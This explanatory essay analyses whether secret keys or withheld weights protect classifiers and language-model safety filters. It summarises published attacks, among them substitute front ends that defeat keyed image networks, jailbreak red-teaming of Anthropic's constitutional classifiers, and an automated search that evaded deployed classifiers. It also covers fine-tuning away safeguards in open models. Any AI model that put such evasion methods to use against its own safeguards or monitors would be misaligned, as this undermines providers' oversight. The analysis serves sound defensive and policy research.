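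One clear advantage of a key over weights is that the operator can draw a new key at random, without looking at past attacks, and expect it to stop most of them. When AprilPyone and Kiya attacked a network trained with one shuffling key and gave the resulting images to a network trained with another, only 5.1% succeeded. But installing a new key means retraining the network, which took 200 passes through the CIFAR-10 data.

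### When the attacker can see the output

Even AprilPyone and Kiya's "black-box" attacker never sees an output produced with the right key, because it queries the network with a wrong one. This could describe an online service that makes every user supply a key. It doesn't fit their other example, a self-driving car that stores its own key, because anyone who puts a sign in front of the car can watch how it reacts. It also doesn't fit a spam filter, which has to apply the right key to everybody's mail.

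If the attacker can see these outputs, they can ignore the key, because the scrambling step and the network together form one fixed classifier. Suppose an operator publishes filter A's weights (4, 2 and 1) and its threshold of 10, but secretly reorders the three features of every input. The result is another linear filter, and the corner search works on it as before. More generally, a shuffle leaves a convex flagged class convex, so the bound of $2DL$ queries still applies, however many keys there are.

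In this small case the attacker could also extract the key. If the filter flags an input with a value of 4 in one feature and 0 in the others, that feature must have the weight of 4, because a weight of 2 would give a score of only 8. The attacker needs at most two such queries to find this feature. With one more query, using a value of 6 in one of the remaining features, the attacker can tell which has the weight of 2 and which has the weight of 1.

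Neural networks are much harder to work out in this way, but an attacker can evade them without doing so. In *Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020), AprilPyone and Kiya repeated two of their earlier attacks on 4 × 4 shuffling, SPSA and NATTACK, this time using scores produced with the correct key. SPSA's success rate rose from 3.0% to 99.7%. NATTACK's rose from 0.2% to 99.9%, although they gave it only a fifth as many rounds. The Square attack succeeded 98.9% of the time with 2,000 queries. An ordinary network was no easier to evade, and the whole-image shuffle that Taran and colleagues had proposed was just as easy.

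AprilPyone and Kiya tried to repair the defence with nine keyed networks. Users see the scores of one network, while a majority vote of all nine decides the label. This reduced the success rates of the three attacks to between 0.8% and 8.9%. However, the attacks relied on the scores of a network with only one of the nine votes, so they had to transfer to the other eight. When all nine networks used 2 × 2 blocks, which made them more alike, SPSA succeeded 58% of the time. An attacker who can see the final label could also attack the vote directly with decision queries, which AprilPyone and Kiya did not test.

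If an attacker can see its outputs, a keyed network with published weights is no better protected than an ordinary network with hidden weights. In both cases the attacker lacks the gradient and has to send queries, and a query limit or a penalty for flagged inputs helps both equally. The key might still be worth having because a short random number is easier to guard than a huge file of weights, but only if the operator can safely publish the weights.

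### Getting round the key with the published weights

Rusu, Calian and colleagues at DeepMind tested block-wise shuffling in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (2022). They gave the attacker the weights, the method and the training data, but no key and no outputs from the deployed system. These are AprilPyone and Kiya's own conditions.

The attacker discards the secret scrambling step and trains a substitute for it, $h_\psi$, while leaving the published network unchanged:

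$$\psi^*=\arg\min_\psi\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(h_\psi(x)),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures the network's error on an image $x$ with correct label $y$. The attacker looks for any front end with which the published network classifies ordinary images correctly. This front end and the network together have usable gradients, so the attacker uses them to create evading images and submits those images to the real system.

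On CIFAR-10, this reduced the accuracy of the shuffling defence from 97.0% to zero. Each colour value changed by at most 8 levels out of 255, the limit AprilPyone and Kiya had used. The attacker did not guess the key or query the system. Under other attacks possible in these conditions, the defence had appeared to keep 69% accuracy when the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the original and altered images was limited.

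The structure of some networks explains why a shuffle offers so little once the weights are public. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and begins by multiplying the list of values in each patch, $v$, by a matrix $E$. If a secret shuffle $P$ acts on patches of the same size, the system computes

$$E(Pv)=(EP)v$$

and $EP$ is simply $E$ with its columns in a different order. The keyed network is therefore an ordinary vision transformer with a rearranged first matrix, and the key is just a piece of information about its weights. An attacker who has all the later layers needs to find only a first step that works with them.

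Rusu and colleagues proposed a keyed defence of their own, called LINAC. For each image, it trains a tiny network to reproduce the colour at every pixel position, starting from random weights that the key determines. It then feeds the activations from the middle of that network to the classifier. LINAC's key has 64 bits, so there are about $1.8\times10^{19}$ possible keys, far fewer than the $10^{61}$ of the shuffle. Rusu and colleagues tried 100,000 wrong keys, and the best gave 57% accuracy on unaltered images, compared with 93% for the right one.

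LINAC resisted attack better than shuffling despite having far fewer possible keys, but not nearly as well as it first appeared to. Its accuracy was 82% on attack images made using an ordinary network. Combining attacks from 23 source networks lowered this to 37%, and the attack using the trained front end lowered it to 35%. Rusu and colleagues do not claim that the defence is robust. They did not let the attacker see outputs under the correct key, so their results don't show how well LINAC would withstand direct queries.

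*Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023) acknowledges that carefully designed attacks can bypass the earlier keyed defence, and proposes a more efficient replacement that also works on large sets of images.

### A fixed key or fresh randomness

A fixed key is the same for every query, so what an attacker learns from one answer still holds for the next. If the system instead draws new random numbers for each input, which Carlini and colleagues accept as a secret, an attacker cannot steal them in advance and the defender does not need to replace anything after a leak.

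Taran and colleagues emphasised in 2019 that a network using randomness without a key has to work under every random setting, so it can't adapt to any one of them as closely as a network trained with a fixed key. Iijima, Shiota and Kiya (2024) combine randomness with secret keys in *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense*. They train four vision transformers, each with its own shuffling key. For every query, the system picks three or all four at random and averages their outputs.

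The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. The gradient attack (APGD, a variant of PGD) runs without the keys, and the Square attack uses the system's real scores.

| System | No attack | Gradient attack | Square attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| One keyed network | 97.7% | 93.8% | 0.4% |
| Average of all four keyed networks | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.5% |
| Random choice of three or four | 98.2% | 98.2% | 76.5% |

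The second row confirms that a single key does not protect against query-based attacks. Averaging four keyed networks hardly helps, and choosing among the networks at random provides nearly all the resistance to the Square attack. With five networks, accuracy under that attack rose to 80.1%. On ImageNet, the random choice raised accuracy under the attack from 7.4% to 67.0%.

But four networks allow only five choices: the four groups of three and the full set. An attacker who submits the same image repeatedly and averages the five distinct scores gets exactly the average of all four networks, since each network appears equally often in the groups of three. That average is the system in the third row, which kept 1.5% accuracy. If all five choices were equally likely, the attacker would need about 11 repetitions on average to see every one. Iijima and colleagues list no attack that averages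 repeated answers, so the 76.5% may mostly reflect the use of an attack designed for consistent answers.

In general, an attacker can average out fresh randomness by repeating queries. Averaging $N$ answers shrinks the random error by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many queries. Randomness is therefore valuable when queries are limited or risky, but it adds much less when the attacker can repeat them freely, because the average behaviour is itself a fixed classifier with inputs that evade it.

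Using several keys gave more protection against leaks. Under the gradient attack, the system's accuracy was still 95.7% after one of the four keys leaked, but fell to 27.9% after two and 0.3% after all four. The 2024 system seems to be the latest in this line of work, and nobody outside the group seems to have published an attack designed for it.

### Inputs that an attacker cannot forge

A secret key is useful in cryptography when there is a proof, or at least strong evidence, that an attack requires it. The scrambling defences use a secret key without such proof or evidence. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) constructs a classifier that does have this support, because anyone who could evade it efficiently could also forge digital signatures.

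In a digital signature scheme, the signer uses a private key to compute a short signature for a message, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Cryptographers believe that signing a new message without the private key would take too much computation to be practical, although an attacker with unlimited time could try every possible signature until one passed the check.

Garg and colleagues start with any classifier $h$ that makes few errors on ordinary inputs but that small changes can fool. They then define a new task in which each input arrives with three parts:

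$$(x,\ \sigma,\ [vk])$$

where $x$ is the original input, σ is its signature and $[vk]$ is the public key for checking it, written in an error-correcting code. The new classifier checks the signature. If the signature is valid, it returns $h(x)$, and otherwise it rejects the input as tampered with.

An attacker receives one of these signed inputs and may change a limited number of bits. Changing only the signature achieves nothing, because $x$ still gets the same label. If the attacker changes $x$, the old signature is no longer valid, and computing a new one would require the private key. The error-correcting code prevents the attacker from substituting a public key whose private key they know. Suppose the code repeats each bit of the public key 201 times and the checker takes a majority vote. Altering one bit of the key would take 101 changes, so an attacker who may make only 100 can't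 alter the key.

An attacker with unlimited computing power can still succeed. If 10 changes to $x$ are enough to fool $h$, and the signature has 64 bits (too few for real use), this attacker can search for a valid signature of the altered input and make at most 74 changes in total, 10 to $x$ and up to 64 to the signature. Evading inputs therefore exist within the permitted distance, but a realistic attacker can't find them. Garg and colleagues prove that for efficient attackers the risk is at most the error rate of $h$ on ordinary inputs, plus a negligible amount.

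This guarantee doesn't rely on secret parameters. Whoever produces the inputs creates a new pair of keys for each one, and the classifier uses only the public key. An attack needs the private key, which stays with the signer. Garg and colleagues also let the attacker query the classifier freely. An operator could publish every weight without weakening the defence, so it meets Kerckhoffs's second requirement.

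The first construction works only if the classifier can reject inputs, but some classifiers, such as a car's sign reader, must always return a label. Garg and colleagues therefore give a second construction that always returns one of two labels. It repeats the signature many times so that the attacker can't alter every copy. Efficient attackers almost never succeed, but attackers with unlimited computing power can make the classifier wrong about half the time. This construction works only for a specially built task and can't be added to an arbitrary classifier.

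Garg and colleagues leave open whether computational hardness can protect natural tasks such as image classification. Their construction makes a signature part of the task, but ordinary photographs don't come with a signature that depends on every pixel. Without one, the classifier must rely on the picture alone, and nobody has shown that finding a small misleading change to a picture is as hard as breaking a cipher. For some tasks it is easy: Garg and colleagues cite an earlier proof by two of them, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, that when an input's features vary independently, an efficient attacker can find evading inputs by changing only a small share of the features.

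Adding signatures to real inputs would help only if the attacker did not control the signing. A camera could sign its pictures so that a classifier could detect later changes, but someone could still put a misleading object in front of the lens. A spammer, however, writes the message and can add the word "thesis" before signing it with a valid key. The signature would show that nobody had altered the message since, but the filter would still have to decide whether it was spam.

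## Withholding a language model's weights as a safety measure

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI use a simpler protection than a keyed classifier. They keep their most capable language models on their own servers and let people use them only through a chat window or a programming interface. Both also run safety classifiers, separate models that screen users' messages and the language model's replies and block prohibited content. An attacker wants a jailbreak, a request worded to get the language model to give an answer its safeguards should have blocked.

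Withholding all of a language model's weights looks like the spam filter case on a larger scale, but holding the only running copy of the model also gives a company advantages other than secrecy.

### What an interface provides

Access through an interface does four separate things for safety:

- Attackers cannot compute gradients, so they have to search with queries or attack a substitute.
- Users cannot retrain the language model until it stops refusing, or switch off the safety classifier.
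- The provider can log requests, ban users and patch weaknesses.
- The provider can withdraw the model altogether.

Of the protections that come from withholding weights, only the attacker's lack of gradients is secrecy in the sense of the query bounds, because it concerns what the attacker knows. The others come from the provider's control over the running copy. If the safety classifier's weights leaked, attackers could compute its gradients themselves, but their messages would still have to pass through the copy on the provider's server. The provider could still ban them, retrain the classifier or shut down the service.

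If the language model's own weights leak, the provider can no longer enforce any of its safeguards, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the safety classifier. The thief already has what the safeguards were protecting, whereas a spammer who steals a filter's weights still has to get mail past the filter.

*Guardrails Under Test*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at the US Military Academy, similarly says that the developer of a closed model can update, restrict or withdraw it, and can see who is using it and for what. The article also reports that open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) that had been altered to stop them refusing requests had almost no guardrails.

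*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), people have fine-tuned (further trained) thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

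A provider can also give up some control by letting users fine-tune its model. In another experiment that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites, researchers removed a closed model's protections through the developer's own fine-tuning service, while the weights stayed secret. The provider's other controls are limited too, because logs of users' requests do not show what they do with the answers, and withdrawing a model does not take back the answers it has already given.

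### A published classifier and an anonymous customer

If a provider publishes its safety classifier's weights but remains the only host of the language model, its monitoring becomes less effective. An attacker can try thousands of wordings on their own copy of the classifier and send the provider only one that passes. A provider that bans people for repeated flags will then have few flags to act on.

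An attacker can't test the whole attack offline without the language model's weights. The language model may refuse the message, or the classifier may block the answer, and the attacker needs those weights to compute either outcome. The attacker can test on an open model instead, but the results may not transfer to the hidden one, and the attacker eventually has to send queries to the real system.

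How much publication reveals also depends on what the classifier reads. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that Anthropic built to guard its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first stage is a linear probe, which estimates the probability that an exchange is harmful as

$$p=\sigma(W^\top\psi+b)$$

where ψ is a list of the language model's internal values, $W$ holds the probe's weights, $b$ is a constant, and σ turns the score into a number between 0 and 1. This is the same kind of weighted sum as in the Hotmail spam filters. But a spammer can see which words a message contains, whereas ψ comes from inside the language model. Someone with $W$ and $b$ but without the language model's weights could not compute the score of a single message, so publishing the probe would reveal little unless the language model leaked too.

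When the probe's score is high enough, which happens for about 5.5% of traffic, the system consults a second classifier and combines the two raw scores:

$$z=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose Anthropic published only the second classifier, and the system blocked every exchange with $z$ above 0. An attacker finds a wording that the public classifier scores at −2, apparently harmless. If the hidden probe scores it at 3, $z$ is 0.75 and the system blocks it. To avoid the block, the attacker would have to lower the public classifier's score to about −3.7, but cannot calculate that target offline.

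OpenAI has published classifiers similar to one it uses internally. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two open safety classifiers that anyone may use and modify. Each reads a written policy and the content to judge, reasons in writing about whether the content breaks the policy, and gives a verdict. OpenAI calls them an open version of the approach behind Safety Reasoner, an internal tool with secret weights that helps protect GPT-5 and the video generator Sora 2.

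The published models, however, differ from Safety Reasoner, the classifier OpenAI deploys. Attackers can practise on them as substitutes, but OpenAI's announcement reports only how accurately they label content, not how often an input that evades them would also evade Safety Reasoner. In areas such as biology, smaller classifiers first select the content that Safety Reasoner reviews, so an attacker who practises on the published models is working on one layer of several.

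The written policy is a little like a key because an operator can keep it private while running public weights, and OpenAI says it can update its policies faster than it could retrain a classifier. But a policy, like a classifier's weights, can't be picked at random, and an attacker who knows roughly what the operator wants to block can write a similar one.

A provider could keep every weight secret but sell unlimited queries to anonymous customers. Attackers couldn't compute gradients, retrain the model or remove the classifier, and the provider could read the queries and patch weaknesses it noticed. But it couldn't tell whether two queries came from the same person, and it couldn't ban anyone, so an attacker could keep searching for inputs that evade the classifier for as long as they could pay.

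The table compares both providers with a developer that publishes the language model itself.

| Protection | Classifier published, accounts monitored | All weights secret, customers anonymous | Language model published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers lack gradients | for the language model only | yes | no |
| Users cannot alter the system | yes | yes | no |
| Logs, bans and patches | yes, but attackers need fewer queries | logs and patches only | no |
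| Withdrawal | yes | yes | no |

Nobody seems to have measured which of the two hypothetical providers would be easier to jailbreak. If a provider has published its classifier, attackers could search for a jailbreak quickly and without the provider seeing. The provider with anonymous customers would face a slower search, but couldn't stop it. Either provider can fix its system once it learns of a jailbreak, but a developer that has published its language model can't fix the copies that attackers hold.

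### How safety classifiers have held up

Anthropic has published several tests of its classifiers against people who did not have the weights. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained one classifier to screen requests and another to screen answers. They started with a written list of permitted and prohibited subjects, the "constitution", and had a language model write examples of both. They then made more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. The classifier for answers reassesses the answer after every token, so it can cut it off partway through.

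Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to test a prototype by attacking it, and about 183 actively participated. They told these red teamers how the system was built and gave them ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Red teamers could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to all ten questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the red teamers spent 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417).

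None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nine succeeded on more than six questions by that standard. When answers had to match the unguarded model's detail, none succeeded on more than five.

The prototype refused about 44% of traffic, far too much for ordinary use. An improved version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and cut the success rate of jailbreaks in automated tests from 86% to 4.4%. Public attackers did better than these figures suggest. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a trial in which 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got it to answer all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

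Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout the trial. In normal service, Anthropic says, it could watch for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, investigate those users, and update the classifiers if it found a weakness. The trial therefore tested hidden weights without much of the control a provider normally has. An automatic grader also helped participants by telling them whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions.

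Attackers later got past the older design with requests and answers that looked harmless when the classifiers judged them separately. Cunningham and colleagues therefore had their classifiers judge each answer together with its request. The table gives the results of four rounds of red-teaming. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of the roughly eight target questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

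| System | Attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

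The last system also needed only 3.5% as much extra computing as the first. Its lower vulnerability rate is less certain because it is based on a single case. If serious vulnerabilities had turned up at random at the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced one or none about 12% of the time. The questions and rewards also changed between some rounds. Outside the bounty programme, expert red teamers found universal jailbreaks for the third system, though this took considerable effort and automated tools.

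A jailbreak can also make the model's answers worse, which makes evasion less useful to the attacker. When Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of hard science questions, it answered 74.2% correctly. When they disguised the questions and answers in the style of two known jailbreaks, it answered 49% correctly with one and 32.3% with the other. The large gap between these two scores suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

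In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated search got past two deployed safety classifiers, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, using only whether each message was flagged. The search took hundreds of thousands of queries on accounts exempt from bans. The finding shows that hidden weights alone do not stop a patient attacker, which makes it strong evidence about providers with anonymous customers. It is much weaker evidence about services that ban users, because the exemption removed one of a provider's main controls. The institute says that repeated flags on a standard account would probably lead to a ban.

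The finding also doesn't show that bans would have worked, because a banned attacker can open more accounts. The UK AI Security Institute recommends looking for suspicious patterns across all traffic instead of judging each exchange alone, which could also catch an attacker who spreads queries over many accounts. Both companies have since developed measures against this attack.

*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the institute, reports that every leading model remained vulnerable, but that for some of them the time needed to find a jailbreak rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. It also reports that open models were 15 times easier to break than closed systems. That figure combines the effects of secret weights and control over the system, because a closed system can include a safety classifier that users cannot remove, whereas anyone who runs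 an open model can leave one out.

### The argument over releasing weights

Developers disagree about whether to publish the weights of their best models. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Anthropic and OpenAI favour closed frontier models, while Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face favour open ones. However, OpenAI also has its own open language models, which it uses to build gpt-oss-safeguard.

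Anthropic's policy in 2025 allowed it to deploy increasingly capable models if safeguards could reduce the risks to an acceptable level. Anthropic hoped its classifiers would make this possible for models that could help people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A separate classifier can work as a safeguard only if the company hosts the model, because anyone with the weights can run the model without the classifier.

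*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) recognises that open models benefit research, but warns that their safeguards are easier to remove, their use is harder to monitor, and nobody can recall the models after release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) stresses that the risks spread irreversibly across borders and that countries share an interest in managing them.

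These reasons all concern control over the running copy, and none depends on attackers being unable to compute gradients, so Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't settle the dispute. A company would be relying on obscurity if it claimed that its classifier was hard to evade because nobody had seen the classifier's weights, but not if it withheld a language model's weights so that nobody could run the model without a classifier.

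Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) make a careful case for openness in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They work at Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organisation, and at Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open models. Open weights let outsiders check a developer's claims and do research that requires access to a model's internals. Organisations can keep sensitive data on their own premises, and security teams can adapt a model to defend their networks without depending on a few suppliers. Openness also spreads influence over AI beyond a small group of companies and countries.

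Tse and colleagues add that red teams with the weights can use the same tools as real adversaries, which makes their tests more realistic than black-box probing. This is true for open models, whose attackers also have the weights. Attackers of a hosted model usually have only the interface, so black-box probing is more realistic there, although it may be less thorough.

Tse and colleagues acknowledge that developers lose control of a model when they release its weights. A host can fix a flaw for every user at once, but a fix for an open model reaches only the people who choose to install it. This limits how far Bellovin and Bush's argument for publishing flaws applies. Publicity helps honest users repair their copies, but someone who wants to misuse the model will keep the flawed one. Fine-tuning an open model on harmless data can also erode its safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues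 therefore want developers to set stricter limits on dangerous capabilities before an open release than before a closed one.

Supporters of open release can also argue that releasing a model may add little risk if an equally capable open model is already available. Bengio and colleagues use the term "marginal risk" for the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. In 2024 the NTIA, a US government agency, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor the risks and act on them. Much more capable open models have come out since, so newer evidence is needed to support that conclusion.

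The size of the largest models provides some protection. Tse and colleagues point out that serving and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise, which in their view concentrates the risk of misuse among well-resourced actors. However, the Combating Terrorism Center notes that cloud companies also host open models, so a customer may need only an account to use one. A cloud company can log activity and ban customers, but it can't control copies of the model held elsewhere.

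A third approach is to filter harmful topics out of a model's training data, which depends on neither secrecy nor hosting. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in a November update, cites evidence that this can make an open model harder to misuse. If a model never learned how to make a particular weapon, publishing its weights does not reveal the method. This approach comes closest to Kerckhoffs's requirement that a system can fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. But the update describes methods for reducing the risks of open models as still immature overall, and filtering can't help where the harmful and useful skills are the same, as they often are in computer security.

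Companies on both sides have a commercial interest in their position. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models that nobody else can offer, and Z.AI gains when more people build on its models. These interests are a reason to look for evidence from outside the companies, though they don't make the arguments wrong.

### How long withholding helps

In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. Epoch AI measures the lag with an index that combines many test results. The average gap on this index was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

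Comparisons between individual models are rough because the scores are uncertain. Kimi K2.6, an open model released in April 2026, scored 151.6, below the 153.5 that Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. The uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes both Gemini 3 Pro's score and the 158.2 that GPT-5.5 scored three days later.

A closed model's weights may stay secret for years, but if open models trail closed ones by four months, someone who wants the same level of capability can download a different model after four months and no longer has to evade anyone's classifier. Withholding weights therefore delays access to a dangerous capability only until another developer releases a downloadable model that has it.

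Other measurements give different delays:

- Epoch's estimate in October 2025 was about three months, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says that the gap had widened slightly by the following May.
- For computer security, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of six to seven months in October 2026.
- *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If this applied to Epoch's four months, the real figure would be nearly eight.
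- Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, cautions that such indices test models in simple, standardised set-ups, without the software that developers train them to use.

The computer security figure is probably more useful than the general one for judging safeguards, because it measures a skill that attackers want. None of these estimates separately measures the gap in knowledge of chemical or biological weapons, the subject of Anthropic's classifiers.

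A software company with early access to a closed model can use the few months before attackers have an equally good open model to find and repair flaws in its products. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model from Z.AI, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly 1,000 dollars each. A classifier on a closed model could not have prevented this, but software makers could have used the preceding months to ship fixes faster. The value of a few months against a biological weapon is less clear, since laboratories and hospitals cannot install a defence overnight.

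A developer that is unsure about a model can also withhold its weights now and publish them later, but as Tse and colleagues note, nobody can close a model once it is open. This favours waiting when the evidence is poor, although each month of delay keeps the weights from researchers and defenders who would have used them.

### Testing a safeguard as if its weights were known

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need more than query access. With the weights, auditors can run stronger attacks, study a model's internal workings and see how it behaves after fine-tuning. A black-box test can also end too early to find a successful attack. If Anthropic had stopped its public trial after five days, it would have reported that nobody got through all eight questions.

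Black-box tests have the advantage of examining the system people actually use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that their results reflect how a system behaves in practice, and that they avoid some of the risks of giving auditors deeper access. It concludes that auditors need at least black-box access, which leaves open when they need more. An example from Anthropic's first programme supports the first point. Sharma and colleagues found that a fault in the software around the classifier let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Testers who studied only the classifier's weights would have missed this.

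A provider might also object that white-box tests overstate the risk of a hosted model, because a tester can retrain the model until it stops refusing and an ordinary customer cannot. The objection is fair if the tester presents the result as today's risk from customers. But a provider that relies on secret weights also needs to know what would happen if they leaked, and the objection does not apply to tests of that risk.

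Reporting the two results separately avoids the problem. For a safety classifier, the provider can compare a team that has the classifier's weights with one that doesn't, testing each with and without bans and patches. The language model would stay on the provider's servers throughout. The table gives invented results for how many of ten prohibited questions each team gets answered.

| Testers | No bans or patches | Bans and patches |
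|---|---|---|
| With the classifier's weights | 8 | 6 |
| Without the classifier's weights | 5 | 1 |

In this example, hiding the weights protects three questions without enforcement of the rules and five with it. Secrecy helps more with enforcement because it forces attackers to send queries that can get them banned. A provider that published only the best result, 1, would leave outsiders unaware that it would rise to 6 if the classifier leaked, while an auditor that published only the worst, 8, would exaggerate the current danger.

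The published evidence covers few combinations of weight access and bans. In both Anthropic's public trial and the UK institute's search, the attackers had no weights and faced no bans. Outside researchers can run the white-box test, in which attackers have the weights, on gpt-oss-safeguard, but the result would apply to Safety Reasoner only to the extent that attacks on one model also work on the other.

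The language model itself needs a different test. An attacker who has its weights can avoid the classifier, the bans and the patches, so testers should assume that none of these apply, fine-tune the model to be as harmful as they can make it, and report what it can then do. A provider can use the result to decide how well to guard the weights. A developer considering an open release needs the same test, because an attacker can do as much with published weights as with stolen ones.
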